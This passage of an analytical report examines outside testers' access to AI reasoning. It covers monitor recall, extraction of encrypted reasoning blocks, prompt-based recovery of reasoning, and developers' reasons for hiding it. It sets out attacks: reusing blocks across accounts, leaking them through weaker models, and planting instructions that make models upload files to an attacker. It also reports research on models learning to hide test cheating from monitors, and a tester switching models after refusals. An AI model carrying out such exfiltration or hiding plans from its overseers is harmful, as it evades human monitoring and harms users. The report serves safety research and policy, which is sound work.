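| 1.00 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 0.95 (with reasoning) | 1.1% | 316 |
| 0.60 (actions and outputs) | 1.7% | 500 |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 600 |
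| 0.40 (actions and outputs, ending early) | 2.5% | 750 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

Testers who know that their recall is 0.6 can compensate with more runs. They need 500 runs to get the same bound that a monitor with a recall of 0.95 gets from 316, which may be feasible. In the last row, an output-only tester has a recall of zero for breaches confined to the reasoning, so even a million clean runs would set no limit on how often those breaches occur.

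The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the tester ran, and the true rate in ordinary use could be higher if the model behaved better because it recognized the test. The calculation also assumes the tester dismissed false alarms correctly, which is harder without seeing the model's reasoning.

### Why outsiders often cannot estimate recall

To calculate recall, a tester needs the total number of real breaches, including those the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues could get this number because the two cheats left distinctive text in the code, so a simple text search could find nearly every case once the researchers knew what to look for. They note that such ground truth is usually hard to obtain, and that their monitors may have missed other, still undiscovered cheats.

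An outside tester can do something similar for breaches with a known visible sign, but the recall measured on those breaches may not apply to others. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, the monitor without the reasoning caught 80% of the instances of one cheat and 40% of the other, although both cheats were simple and came from the same model.

Testers can also plant breaches and count how many the monitor catches, as METR did with artificial examples of sandbagging. They need enough examples, because a monitor that catches eight out of ten could plausibly have a true recall as low as 0.49, which would roughly double the upper bound compared with perfect recall. The planted breaches also have to resemble real ones, and a tester who has never seen how a model reasons when it hides something has little basis for judging whether they do.

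Another way to estimate the total number of breaches is to compare the flags from two monitors. If one catches 20 breaches, the other catches 25, and 10 of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. This assumes that the monitors miss breaches independently. Two monitors that can't see the reasoning will miss the same hidden breaches, so the estimated total will be too low and their recall will look too high.

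Measuring recall on an open-weight model avoids this problem, but the result may not carry over to a commercial model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol within months of each other, yet found that monitors could read one substantially better than the other.

Even a developer with full access can have too few breaches to test its monitor. During one training run, OpenAI's sandbagging test seemed to show monitorability falling. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging in the test. Many of the apparent cases were ordinary wrong answers that were, by chance, more common when the model had a reason to do badly, so the monitor had no intent to detect. The researchers corrected this by using part of the data to choose questions on which the model seemed to sandbag, and the rest to score the monitor. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of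 the questions qualified, which was too few to report a score under OpenAI's rules.

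## Recovering hidden reasoning without permission

Outsiders have repeatedly obtained reasoning that providers meant to hide. In 2026, one team read encrypted reasoning blocks from three companies, and others got models to write out their reasoning where a customer could see it. Hiding reasoning therefore doesn't reliably keep it from outsiders. These methods are little help to most testers, though, because providers restrict extraction in their terms and block the methods they learn about.

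### Reusing encrypted blocks

Matthew Green reported on Cryptography Engineering in May 2026 that he could reuse encrypted reasoning blocks, though he could not read or alter them. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an unmodified block out of order, in a different conversation, and even from a different account. OpenAI also accepted a block from one of its models in a request to another. Green inferred that each company probably protected every customer's reasoning with a single key.

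A model may ignore a reasoning block that the provider accepts, and most of the blocks Green reused had no visible effect. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the same number came up unprompted when Green sent the block from another account. He couldn't turn this into a way to read hidden reasoning. When he had told the model to keep something from the user, it mostly did so even after he moved the block to another account.

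Green also found that the amount of reasoning could reveal a secret in a model's instructions, even when the model would not state it. An observer could infer the secret from the size of the block, the token count or the response time. Better encryption would not fix this, because the information comes from how long the model reasons.

Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. He still urged both companies to stop accepting blocks across conversations and accounts, though he admitted he could not say exactly what harm would follow.

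Companies train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. In August, Panfilov and colleagues passed reasoning blocks from strong models to weaker ones from the same company and induced the weaker models to write out the contents. The strong model never had to disclose its reasoning itself, and a company monitoring only that model for suspicious requests would not have detected the attack.

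The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026. Panfilov and colleagues found that 82% to 89% of the recovered texts, depending on the company, were within 5% of the billed length. They recovered about five times as much text as the summaries contained. They estimated that recovering 10,000 pieces of reasoning would cost about $720.

Claude Fable 5 was an exception. No other Claude model in the tests could use its blocks, so Anthropic evidently had a way to restrict them before it received the report. Wide compatibility was useful because it let customers switch models partway through a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning.

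### Secrets and instructions that users could not see

The flaw also put customers' data at risk. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, for example to let others reproduce a result, and these logs may include encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services.

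Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. The totals include benchmark runs in which researchers had given the model an invented identity, so some of the personal data was fictional. Sessions from real users still contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers used a language model to identify the private items and deleted the secrets after counting them.

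Of 704 sensitive items in the real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, and others may have remained in the block after the user removed them from the visible text. Asking the model to clean up a session could make the problem worse, because the model tended to list the values it was about to remove in its hidden reasoning. Users can't redact blocks they can't read, so the only safe course is to delete all the blocks before sharing a log.

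An attacker could also use a block to carry instructions. In one demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues prepared a block with an instruction to copy presentation files to an outside server. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script that would add a thank-you slide to a presentation. With the block in its history, the model treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the file.

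In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.7 resumed a research task from a log containing a planted block and uploaded its notes to the attacker's server after every update. Someone who read the script or watched the network traffic in these tests could have noticed the uploads. But the instruction did not appear in the visible conversation, so they might have concluded that the model had decided on its own to leak data. Testers who resumed other people's published sessions risked making the same mistake.

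The researchers reported the attacks to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three providers before publishing. All three providers acknowledged the report and tightened their checks, for instance by tying a block to the conversation and model that produced it. By August, the attacks no longer worked.

These repairs prevent strangers from reusing a block, but a model still has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so anyone who can get the model to repeat that reasoning can recover it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted blocks "semi-hidden" at best. They suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that many more people could check it.

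### Getting a model to reason in the open

Other researchers have used ordinary requests without tampering with the blocks. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues tested whether showing a model examples with visible reasoning would lead it to include its own reasoning in its reply. For open-weight models, they compared the visible text with the model's internal reasoning from the same run and from a run on the same question without the examples.

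They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many words two texts share in the same order. When they simply asked Qwen3-14B to repeat its reasoning, the visible text scored 0.141 against the internal text. With the examples, it scored 0.618. The method worked less well on a much larger Qwen3 model, which reached only 0.188.

A high score in this comparison can mislead a tester, because the examples may change how the model reasons. Qwen3.6-27B's visible text scored 0.621 when compared with its internal reasoning from the same run, but only 0.158 when compared with its reasoning from a run without the examples. A tester could therefore recover a fairly accurate copy of reasoning that the model would not normally produce.

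Another experiment casts doubt on whether such text records a particular run. Lu and colleagues ran each question several times and compared the visible text with internal reasoning from the same run and from the other runs. For Qwen3-14B, the average similarity scores were 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for the other runs, so most of the resemblance came from the question and the model's usual way of answering it. A tester who wants to know why a model failed on a particular run needs the reasoning from that run.

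The researchers excluded commercial models from their main tests but report a trial on Gemini 3.5 Flash in an appendix. The model produced visible reasoning in the expected format 94% of the time. This text was useful for training another model, but the researchers could not tell how closely it matched Gemini's hidden reasoning because they had no access to that reasoning.

They also tried three defenses on the Qwen models. Two prompt-only defenses made little difference overall. The third used further training and reduced Qwen3-14B's score from 0.482 to 0.154, but it did not stop the exposure completely. None was a provider's actual defense, so a commercial model might do better or worse.

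In September, Luo, Ren and colleagues compared leading commercial models in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026). They used a standard API feature to give each model a separate place to write its intermediate work, and turned off built-in reasoning where the provider allowed it. The table gives accuracy on 80 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning in the open | Built-in hidden reasoning |
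|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 93.8% | 97.5% |

On these problems, visible reasoning produced most of the accuracy gain that hidden reasoning does. It produced a smaller share of that gain on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where Opus 4.8 scored 24% without reasoning, 27% with visible reasoning and 33% with hidden reasoning. Those differences amount to only a few questions. Astra's result is harder to interpret because its built-in reasoning was still on at a low level and may have contributed to it.

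Luo and colleagues first tried the method on two open-weight models, where the visible text resembled the models' normal reasoning in wording and structure. They acknowledge that they cannot establish the same resemblance for the commercial models. In most of their tests, the built-in reasoning was off, so there was no hidden text to recover. The method may show how a model tends to reason, but it cannot recover the model's reasoning from an earlier incident.

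The comparison is useful for describing differences in reasoning style. The researchers divided each solution into pieces of reasoning, counting a return to an earlier stage as a new piece. The median number of pieces per solution was 27 for Astra, 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 for Opus 4.8 and 136 for Sonnet 5. Astra tried fewer alternatives and often skipped simple arithmetic.

Astra's shorter text was also less useful to weaker models. When Luo and colleagues gave these models Astra's work on a problem, the models sometimes answered incorrectly even though the text contained the correct answer. Developers often use a weaker model to monitor reasoning, so very compact reasoning might also make monitoring less reliable. The experiment did not test this, because the weaker models were solving problems rather than looking for misbehavior.

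Luo and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies have continued to add defenses. In October, Anthropic said that new defenses had reduced suspected reasoning extraction from Claude by up to 99% (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*). Because the figure covers suspected extraction, it does not directly measure attempts that Anthropic failed to recognize.

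### Testers who follow the rules

Within days of releasing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI began warning people who probed the model's reasoning. Ars Technica reported the warnings, and Landymore quotes the emails in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. OpenAI accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and said they might lose access to the model after further violations.

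Some users thought they had done little to warrant a warning. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) describes a prompt engineer at Scale AI who got one after telling o1-mini not to mention its "reasoning trace". Others reported that the word "reasoning" was enough to trigger a warning. These users were guessing at what an automated system had detected, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

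One of the emails went to Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programs for generative AI, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak*. These programs reward people for reporting flaws. Figueroa complained that his jailbreaks had put him on a list of users to ban. "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" he wrote in a post quoted in Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. He mentioned his jailbreaks in general, so it is not clear that questions about o1's reasoning prompted the email.

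His case shows a gap in the protection a bounty offers. Mozilla's program, 0DIN, accepts reports of flaws in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. But Mozilla can't stop those companies from enforcing their own terms, so a tester could earn a reward for reporting a flaw and still lose the account they used to find it.

Researchers still risk losing their accounts. In a 2024 statement on content moderation, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. OpenAI says on its help page that continued violations after a warning may lead to permanent deactivation, although users can appeal. According to Lu and colleagues, the major providers' 2026 terms restrict reverse engineering, automated extraction of outputs and the use of outputs to train competing models.

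*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith safety testing. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action against them. The paper proposes a safe harbor, in which developers promise not to do either to people who test in good faith.

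Without a general promise, protection depends on what a company grants to particular testers. OpenAI, for example, exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans for the attack on its classifier. Green got only an identity check. OpenAI's coding assistant stopped partway through his experiments until he uploaded pictures of his driver's license. Later, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants refused to help him look for the models' confidential instructions, so he switched to Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, which did not refuse. The restrictions delayed Green even though he had given his name and reported his findings, and an attacker could have avoided them by starting with Kimi.

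A safe harbor would let more people test without risking their accounts, and it might have revealed the flaw in the encrypted blocks sooner. But it would not entitle anyone to readable reasoning.

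## Why developers withhold raw reasoning

A developer could promise not to ban good-faith testers and still refuse to show them raw reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning included competitive advantage and not wanting to show users an "unaligned chain of thought" (quoted by Willison). Since then, developers have said much more about rivals copying their models, and researchers have found dangerous and private material in hidden reasoning. These are fairly good reasons to keep raw reasoning from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from testers the developer has vetted.

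### Leaving the reasoning untrained

OpenAI acknowledged when it launched o1 that a developer that wants to monitor a model's reasoning has to avoid training that reasoning to look good, because the model might learn to hide its plans. But reasoning that hasn't been trained this way will sometimes be offensive, dangerous or false, and if customers could read it, the developer would have a reason to clean it up. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 essay from Asimov's Addendum, lists this worry as one of OpenAI's two main incentives for hiding the reasoning, along with protection from competitors.

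Baker and colleagues tested the first part of this argument on the coding model that had learned to skip its tests. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how they lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The penalized model cheated less than an unpenalized version and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

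OpenAI published an example from each version. The unpenalized model wrote in its reasoning that it would skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalized model discussed possible causes of a bug, then rewrote a test so that it could not fail, with little warning in its reasoning.

The model could hide its plan more easily in this experiment than it usually could, because the monitor that set the penalty read only the reasoning. A monitor that also read the code could have seen the rewritten test. OpenAI designed the experiment this way to isolate the effect of the penalty. The result still shows that a model can learn to keep a plan out of its reasoning while carrying it out.

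OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on reasoning. It acknowledged that the resulting reasoning might break its content policies and be unfit for users, and suggested that a separate model could summarize or sanitize it. This is a good reason to give the public summaries, but it doesn't apply to testers, who don't need presentable text and are often looking for the passages a sanitizer would remove.

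A developer might argue that embarrassing excerpts published by testers could tempt it to train the reasoning after all. But the developer's own staff already read the reasoning and could give in to the same temptation. The developer could also let testers read the reasoning but limit what they quote.

### Accidental grading

Developers that hide a model's reasoning from customers may still influence that reasoning during training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown some models' reasoning to the automated graders used in their training. These graders are language models that score another model's attempt at a task, and the score helps determine the reward. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to scan its training runs for such mistakes.

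OpenAI shared a draft of its study with Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, before publication. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it did repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's monitorability.

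Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while both of OpenAI's measurements looked normal. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

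Such a small effect could still matter because the training runs are so large. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's verdicts. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, those verdicts would cover up to

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and various amounts of training did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. This is good evidence about these properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a model might learn to drop rare, incriminating remarks at a different speed.

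Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training.

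Both companies were withholding raw reasoning from customers when they made these mistakes, so withholding it did not prevent the pressure they were trying to avoid. Pressure can also come from sources other than grading. Redwood Research notes that a new model may pick up habits from the older models whose outputs it trains on, and that rewarding good answers can change how a model reasons. It thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading.

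Public display could still do harm, since it could give developers a reason to do deliberately what happened here by accident. But the accidents are a good reason to let outsiders check. Redwood Research could not check fully, even with OpenAI's cooperation, because the scale of the training is commercially sensitive. It said the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

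The benefit that withholding is supposed to protect has also shrunk. In earlier work on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI described the reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. It then reported that monitoring had become harder in GPT-6 Astra. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites warnings from safety researchers that changes in Astra could make abuse harder to detect and investigate, and calls for mandatory independent auditing. If a developer's own monitoring is becoming less reliable, the developer has more to gain from letting a second group read the reasoning.

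### Rivals who copy a model

Developers' strongest commercial reason for withholding raw reasoning is that rivals could use it for distillation. Unlike the answer alone, the reasoning shows how the model broke the problem down and what it tried, and a rival's student model can learn to imitate each step. Panfilov and colleagues note that reasoning may also reveal the methods a developer used in training.

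Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation is also a security risk, because a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. If a rival publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic adds that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips by giving foreign companies another way to catch up.

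In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that two of them had tried to obtain its reasoning. DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax had over 13 million, and Anthropic describes its campaign as aimed at coding and tool use, with no mention of hidden reasoning. Most of the traffic therefore came from a campaign that may have needed only the outputs ordinary customers receive.

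The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. According to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defenses.

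These reports contain little information about how much the rivals gained. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. Toner (2026), who leads a security research center at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she said that public information does not establish how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI development, and that it is unlikely to be the main factor. A rival can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of training, but not to steal a whole model. Hackers and dishonest employees, by contrast, can take the weights or the training methods themselves.

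Vetted testers add little to the distillation risk. METR's search for sandbagging in GPT-5 covered 789 long runs, whereas the distillation campaigns that the companies reported involved between 100,000 and 13 million exchanges. A developer can also limit how much reasoning a tester may copy, and can sue a tester who passes it to a competitor.

Developers must vet researchers thoroughly before giving them raw reasoning. Anthropic lists security research programs, along with educational and startup accounts, among the routes that distillers most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. A developer that gave raw reasoning to anyone who claimed to be a researcher would soon be giving it to rivals. This danger hardly applies to a government institute or an evaluator the developer has worked with for years.

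Defenses against distillation can also flag honest testers. Semafor reports that OpenAI looks for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Automated red-teaming involves scoring many responses, and a tester studying hidden reasoning may well try to extract it. Toner warns that defenses against distillation are likely to flag legitimate use by mistake.

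Newer defenses seem to work well, and OpenAI's results are as strong as those Anthropic reported in October. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of attacks that try to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer can control access to the reasoning this tightly, it can show the reasoning to a few testers without exposing it to everyone else.

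### What a rival can learn from summaries

Hiding raw reasoning protects a model only if rivals can't get much of the same benefit from the visible output. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested this on GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that shows only answers and summaries. They used an open-weight model's visible reasoning to train a second model that reconstructs plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a summary. They then trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reconstructions. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173.

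The table shows the student's accuracy after different kinds of training. MATH500 is a set of competition-level mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. The reconstructions in the table relied on DeepSeek's R1.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
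| R1's own reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The increase from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 overstates the method's benefit, because training on answers alone had made the student slightly worse. The gain over the untrained student was 4.8 percentage points rather than 7.6. Part of the benefit also came from R1's freely available reasoning. A rival who trained on that reasoning, without querying GPT-5.4 mini, would have reached 72.2% on MATH500 and matched the best reconstructions on JEEBench. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, R1's reasoning led to a higher MATH500 score than the reconstructions did, 59.6% compared with 52.4%.

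R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so its reasoning was a good substitute. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the rival can read. When they replaced R1 with a much weaker model, training on that model's own reasoning reduced the student's JEEBench score to 19.7%, but training on reconstructions made with it raised the score to 31.6%.

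The researchers couldn't measure how much GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning would have helped, because they never had it. They could make that comparison with R1 as the target, again using the weak model for the reconstructions. On JEEBench, the student scored 28.3% before training, 29.7% after training on reasoning reconstructed from answers, 36.3% when the reconstructions also used summaries, and 43.7% with R1's real reasoning. Reconstructions that used the summaries therefore produced about half the gain of the real reasoning. On MATH500, even the real reasoning improved the student's score by only one point.

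Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with open-weight Qwen3 models as teachers. Judging by their averages, a student trained on summaries was about 77% as accurate as one trained on the teacher's raw reasoning, and a student trained on answers alone was about 46% as accurate. These summaries helped directly, whereas GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had severely damaged the student's performance until the researchers turned them into longer reasoning. How useful a summary is evidently depends on how the summarizer writes it and how the rival trains on it. In OpenAI's own experiment, as O'Shei describes it, exact reasoning also worked better than high-level summaries for teaching a student coding and defensive security.

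Summaries therefore help rivals, though less than raw reasoning does. Zhang and colleagues are right that hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent copying, but in their own R1 comparison it did reduce the benefit of copying. A developer worried mainly about rivals might reasonably decide to withdraw summaries as well, but most outside testers would then lose their only view of the reasoning, and rivals could still train on answers and on open-weight models. The developer could avoid some of this loss by giving vetted testers the raw text before withdrawing summaries from everyone else.

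### Dangerous and private material

Developers let models think through dangerous requests before refusing them. A developer that displayed this reasoning would have to either prevent such thoughts or publish them. Panfilov and colleagues accept this as a point in favor of encryption, which they otherwise criticize.

The risk of revealing harmful information is a strong reason to hide raw reasoning from the public, because an attacker who could read it would not have to defeat the safeguards on the answer. The case is much weaker for testers of dangerous abilities, since developers already give some of them helpful-only models, which produce the same sort of information on request. A developer that trusts a tester with such a model has no obvious reason to withhold another model's reasoning about why it refused a question about weapons.

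A business may put confidential instructions in its system prompt. If the model repeats them while it reasons, displaying the reasoning would show them to the business's customers. But hiding the reasoning also causes privacy problems, as happened with published session logs that contained passwords and personal details.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that providers should at least disclose when personal information enters the hidden reasoning and explain how they protect it. They also raise the possibility of deleting the reasoning after each turn so that nobody can steal it later, which some Qwen models offer as an option. Deletion would protect privacy better than encryption, but investigators could not review the reasoning after an incident unless someone had kept a copy.

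Most red-teaming involves no customer data, because the testers write the prompts and invent the people in them. The privacy argument applies to testers mainly when they examine real conversations, as they might after an incident. A developer could remove names and passwords from those records before sharing them.

### User experience and competitive advantage

Raw reasoning can be unpleasant to read. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's 2026 blog post, notes that open-weight models' reasoning can be long and confusing, and says this is probably a good reason to separate it from what users normally see. Participants in the error-finding study described earlier had similar complaints.

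Many users still want to see the raw reasoning. Asimov's Addendum describes DeepSeek's decision to show R1's full reasoning as hugely popular, and says it put pressure on Western companies to follow. Some users found that the reasoning helped them check how the model had reached its conclusion. A developer can serve both the users who want the reasoning and those who don't by hiding it by default and letting people open it. User experience therefore justifies the default setting, but it doesn't explain why a customer who asks for the reasoning can't have it. It is even less of a reason to refuse a tester, who has chosen to read the reasoning even though it is tedious.

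OpenAI's o1 statement did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison took it to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning, which is the distillation argument again. It could also cover trade secrets that a person might learn by reading the reasoning, such as a technique the developer had taught the model. A few thousand transcripts might be enough to reveal such a secret, so the small scale of a tester's access is less reassuring here than for distillation, and a confidentiality agreement would be a more useful safeguard.

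Toner told the Senate committee that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help the public and governments understand risks. She opposed forcing companies to disclose anything that would damage their competitiveness, but argued that they could disclose most information of public interest without such damage if they did so appropriately. Her examples include test results, the goals developers train models to pursue, and developers' reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient. Raw reasoning is not among her examples, and it is more commercially sensitive than most of them. Her argument is therefore more useful for deciding how to share raw reasoning than for showing that companies should publish it.

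### Wider access and its limits

Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, think that, economic concerns aside, giving users the unedited reasoning would be better for safety, because a large and varied public would then oversee the models alongside a small group of safety researchers. O'Shei makes a similar argument from a customer's perspective. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, and the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in the reasoning. If nobody outside the developer can read it, a harmful process may run for longer before anyone notices.

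Letting many users read the reasoning would help most with rare failures. If a model reveals a worrying intention once in a million conversations, a team that reads ten thousand transcripts will probably miss it, while a large user base would produce many examples. Users also know things about their own work that an outside evaluator doesn't, such as whether a file the model mentions exists. Most users would not read the reasoning carefully, though, and experts and AI monitors miss errors even when they read carefully.

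Developers would probably reply that the economic concerns cannot be dismissed, because the companies pay for the training and rivals would be the first to benefit from public reasoning. They could add that public reasoning would help people design jailbreaks, as the summaries of o1's reasoning did, and that the incentive to clean up the reasoning would grow as more people read it. These are serious objections to showing everyone the reasoning of the newest models.

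Panfilov and colleagues' more modest suggestion, that developers eventually stop encrypting older models' reasoning, addresses some of these concerns. A model's reasoning loses commercial value once rivals can read equally good reasoning from an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues' results illustrate this, since the student gained little from GPT-5.4 mini that it could not gain from R1's public reasoning. A developer could use that comparison to decide when to release a model's reasoning, instead of choosing a fixed number of years.

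Delayed release would let outsiders check old summaries against the original reasoning and measure how often the summaries were misleading. It would be less useful for judging the newest models, as the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Some risks would also remain, because an old model's reasoning may still contain dangerous information, and a jailbreak built from it might work on a newer model. Developers would also know during training that they would eventually have to publish the reasoning, which could tempt them to tidy it, although a delay of several years should weaken that temptation.

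Developers could also show different amounts of reasoning to different readers. Asimov's Addendum proposes full reasoning for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and records that regulators can audit. Full access for businesses is the hardest of these to reconcile with the distillation argument, because a business customer could generate reasoning in bulk. Researchers and regulators could do much of their work with a sample, as long as the developer cannot choose it to its own advantage.

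For the most sensitive material, Toner suggests having independent auditors work at the company's facilities under a nondisclosure agreement. She proposes this for confidential information in general, but it would suit raw reasoning well. An auditor could read the text and compare it with the summaries while the company kept control of every copy. This would address most of the concern about distillation, and the developer would not need to make the reasoning presentable first.

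## What access outside testers have been given

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing a few outside evaluators into their offices, much as Toner suggests. Before that, most testers worked from their own offices through an API, and the developer decided case by case whether they could read raw reasoning.

The table lists the main arrangements since o1. Some covered a company's monitoring systems or records instead of a single model. A single month is usually the date of publication or announcement. "Not confirmed" means the tester may or may not have had the raw reasoning, and "probably" means the work would be hard to do without it.

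| Date | Developer | Tester | Model or system | Raw reasoning | Other access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Sept. 2024 | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research | o1-preview, o1 | Not confirmed | — | — |
| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, others | o3 | Not confirmed | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards | Two to three weeks at most |
| May–Aug. 2025 | OpenAI | UK AISI | Safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Safety monitors' reasoning | Helpful-only models, internal policy guidance | At least three months |
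| July 2025 | OpenAI | CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | Not confirmed | Early access | — |
| Aug. 2025 | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research | GPT-5 | Yes | For METR, answers to a checklist | — |
| Nov. 2025 | OpenAI | METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Yes | A statement about training | — |
| Feb.–Mar. 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR | Most capable internal models | Yes | Non-public information on abilities, use and monitoring | Four weeks |
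| Mar. 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Internal monitoring | Not confirmed | Internal systems and staff | Three weeks |
| Apr. 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK AISI | Three Claude models, GPT-5 | Claude models only | — | — |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | "Railfree" version, questionnaire answers | — |
| July–Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | METR, Redwood Research | Internal monitoring | Not confirmed | Code, documents, interviews | Three weeks |
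| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | METR | Agents in the Hugging Face incident | Probably | Work on OpenAI's premises | Six days |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not confirmed | — | — |
| Oct. 2026 | Anthropic | UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and other Claude models | Yes | Cybersecurity safeguards off | — |
| Oct. 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Models and safety practices | Probably | Employee-like access for six people | — |
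| Nov. 2026 | OpenAI | Apollo Research | Training, evaluations and internal use | Probably | Training data, monitoring records | Four months |
| Nov. 2026 | OpenAI | METR | Largest reinforcement learning run | Probably | Intermediate versions, monitoring records | — |
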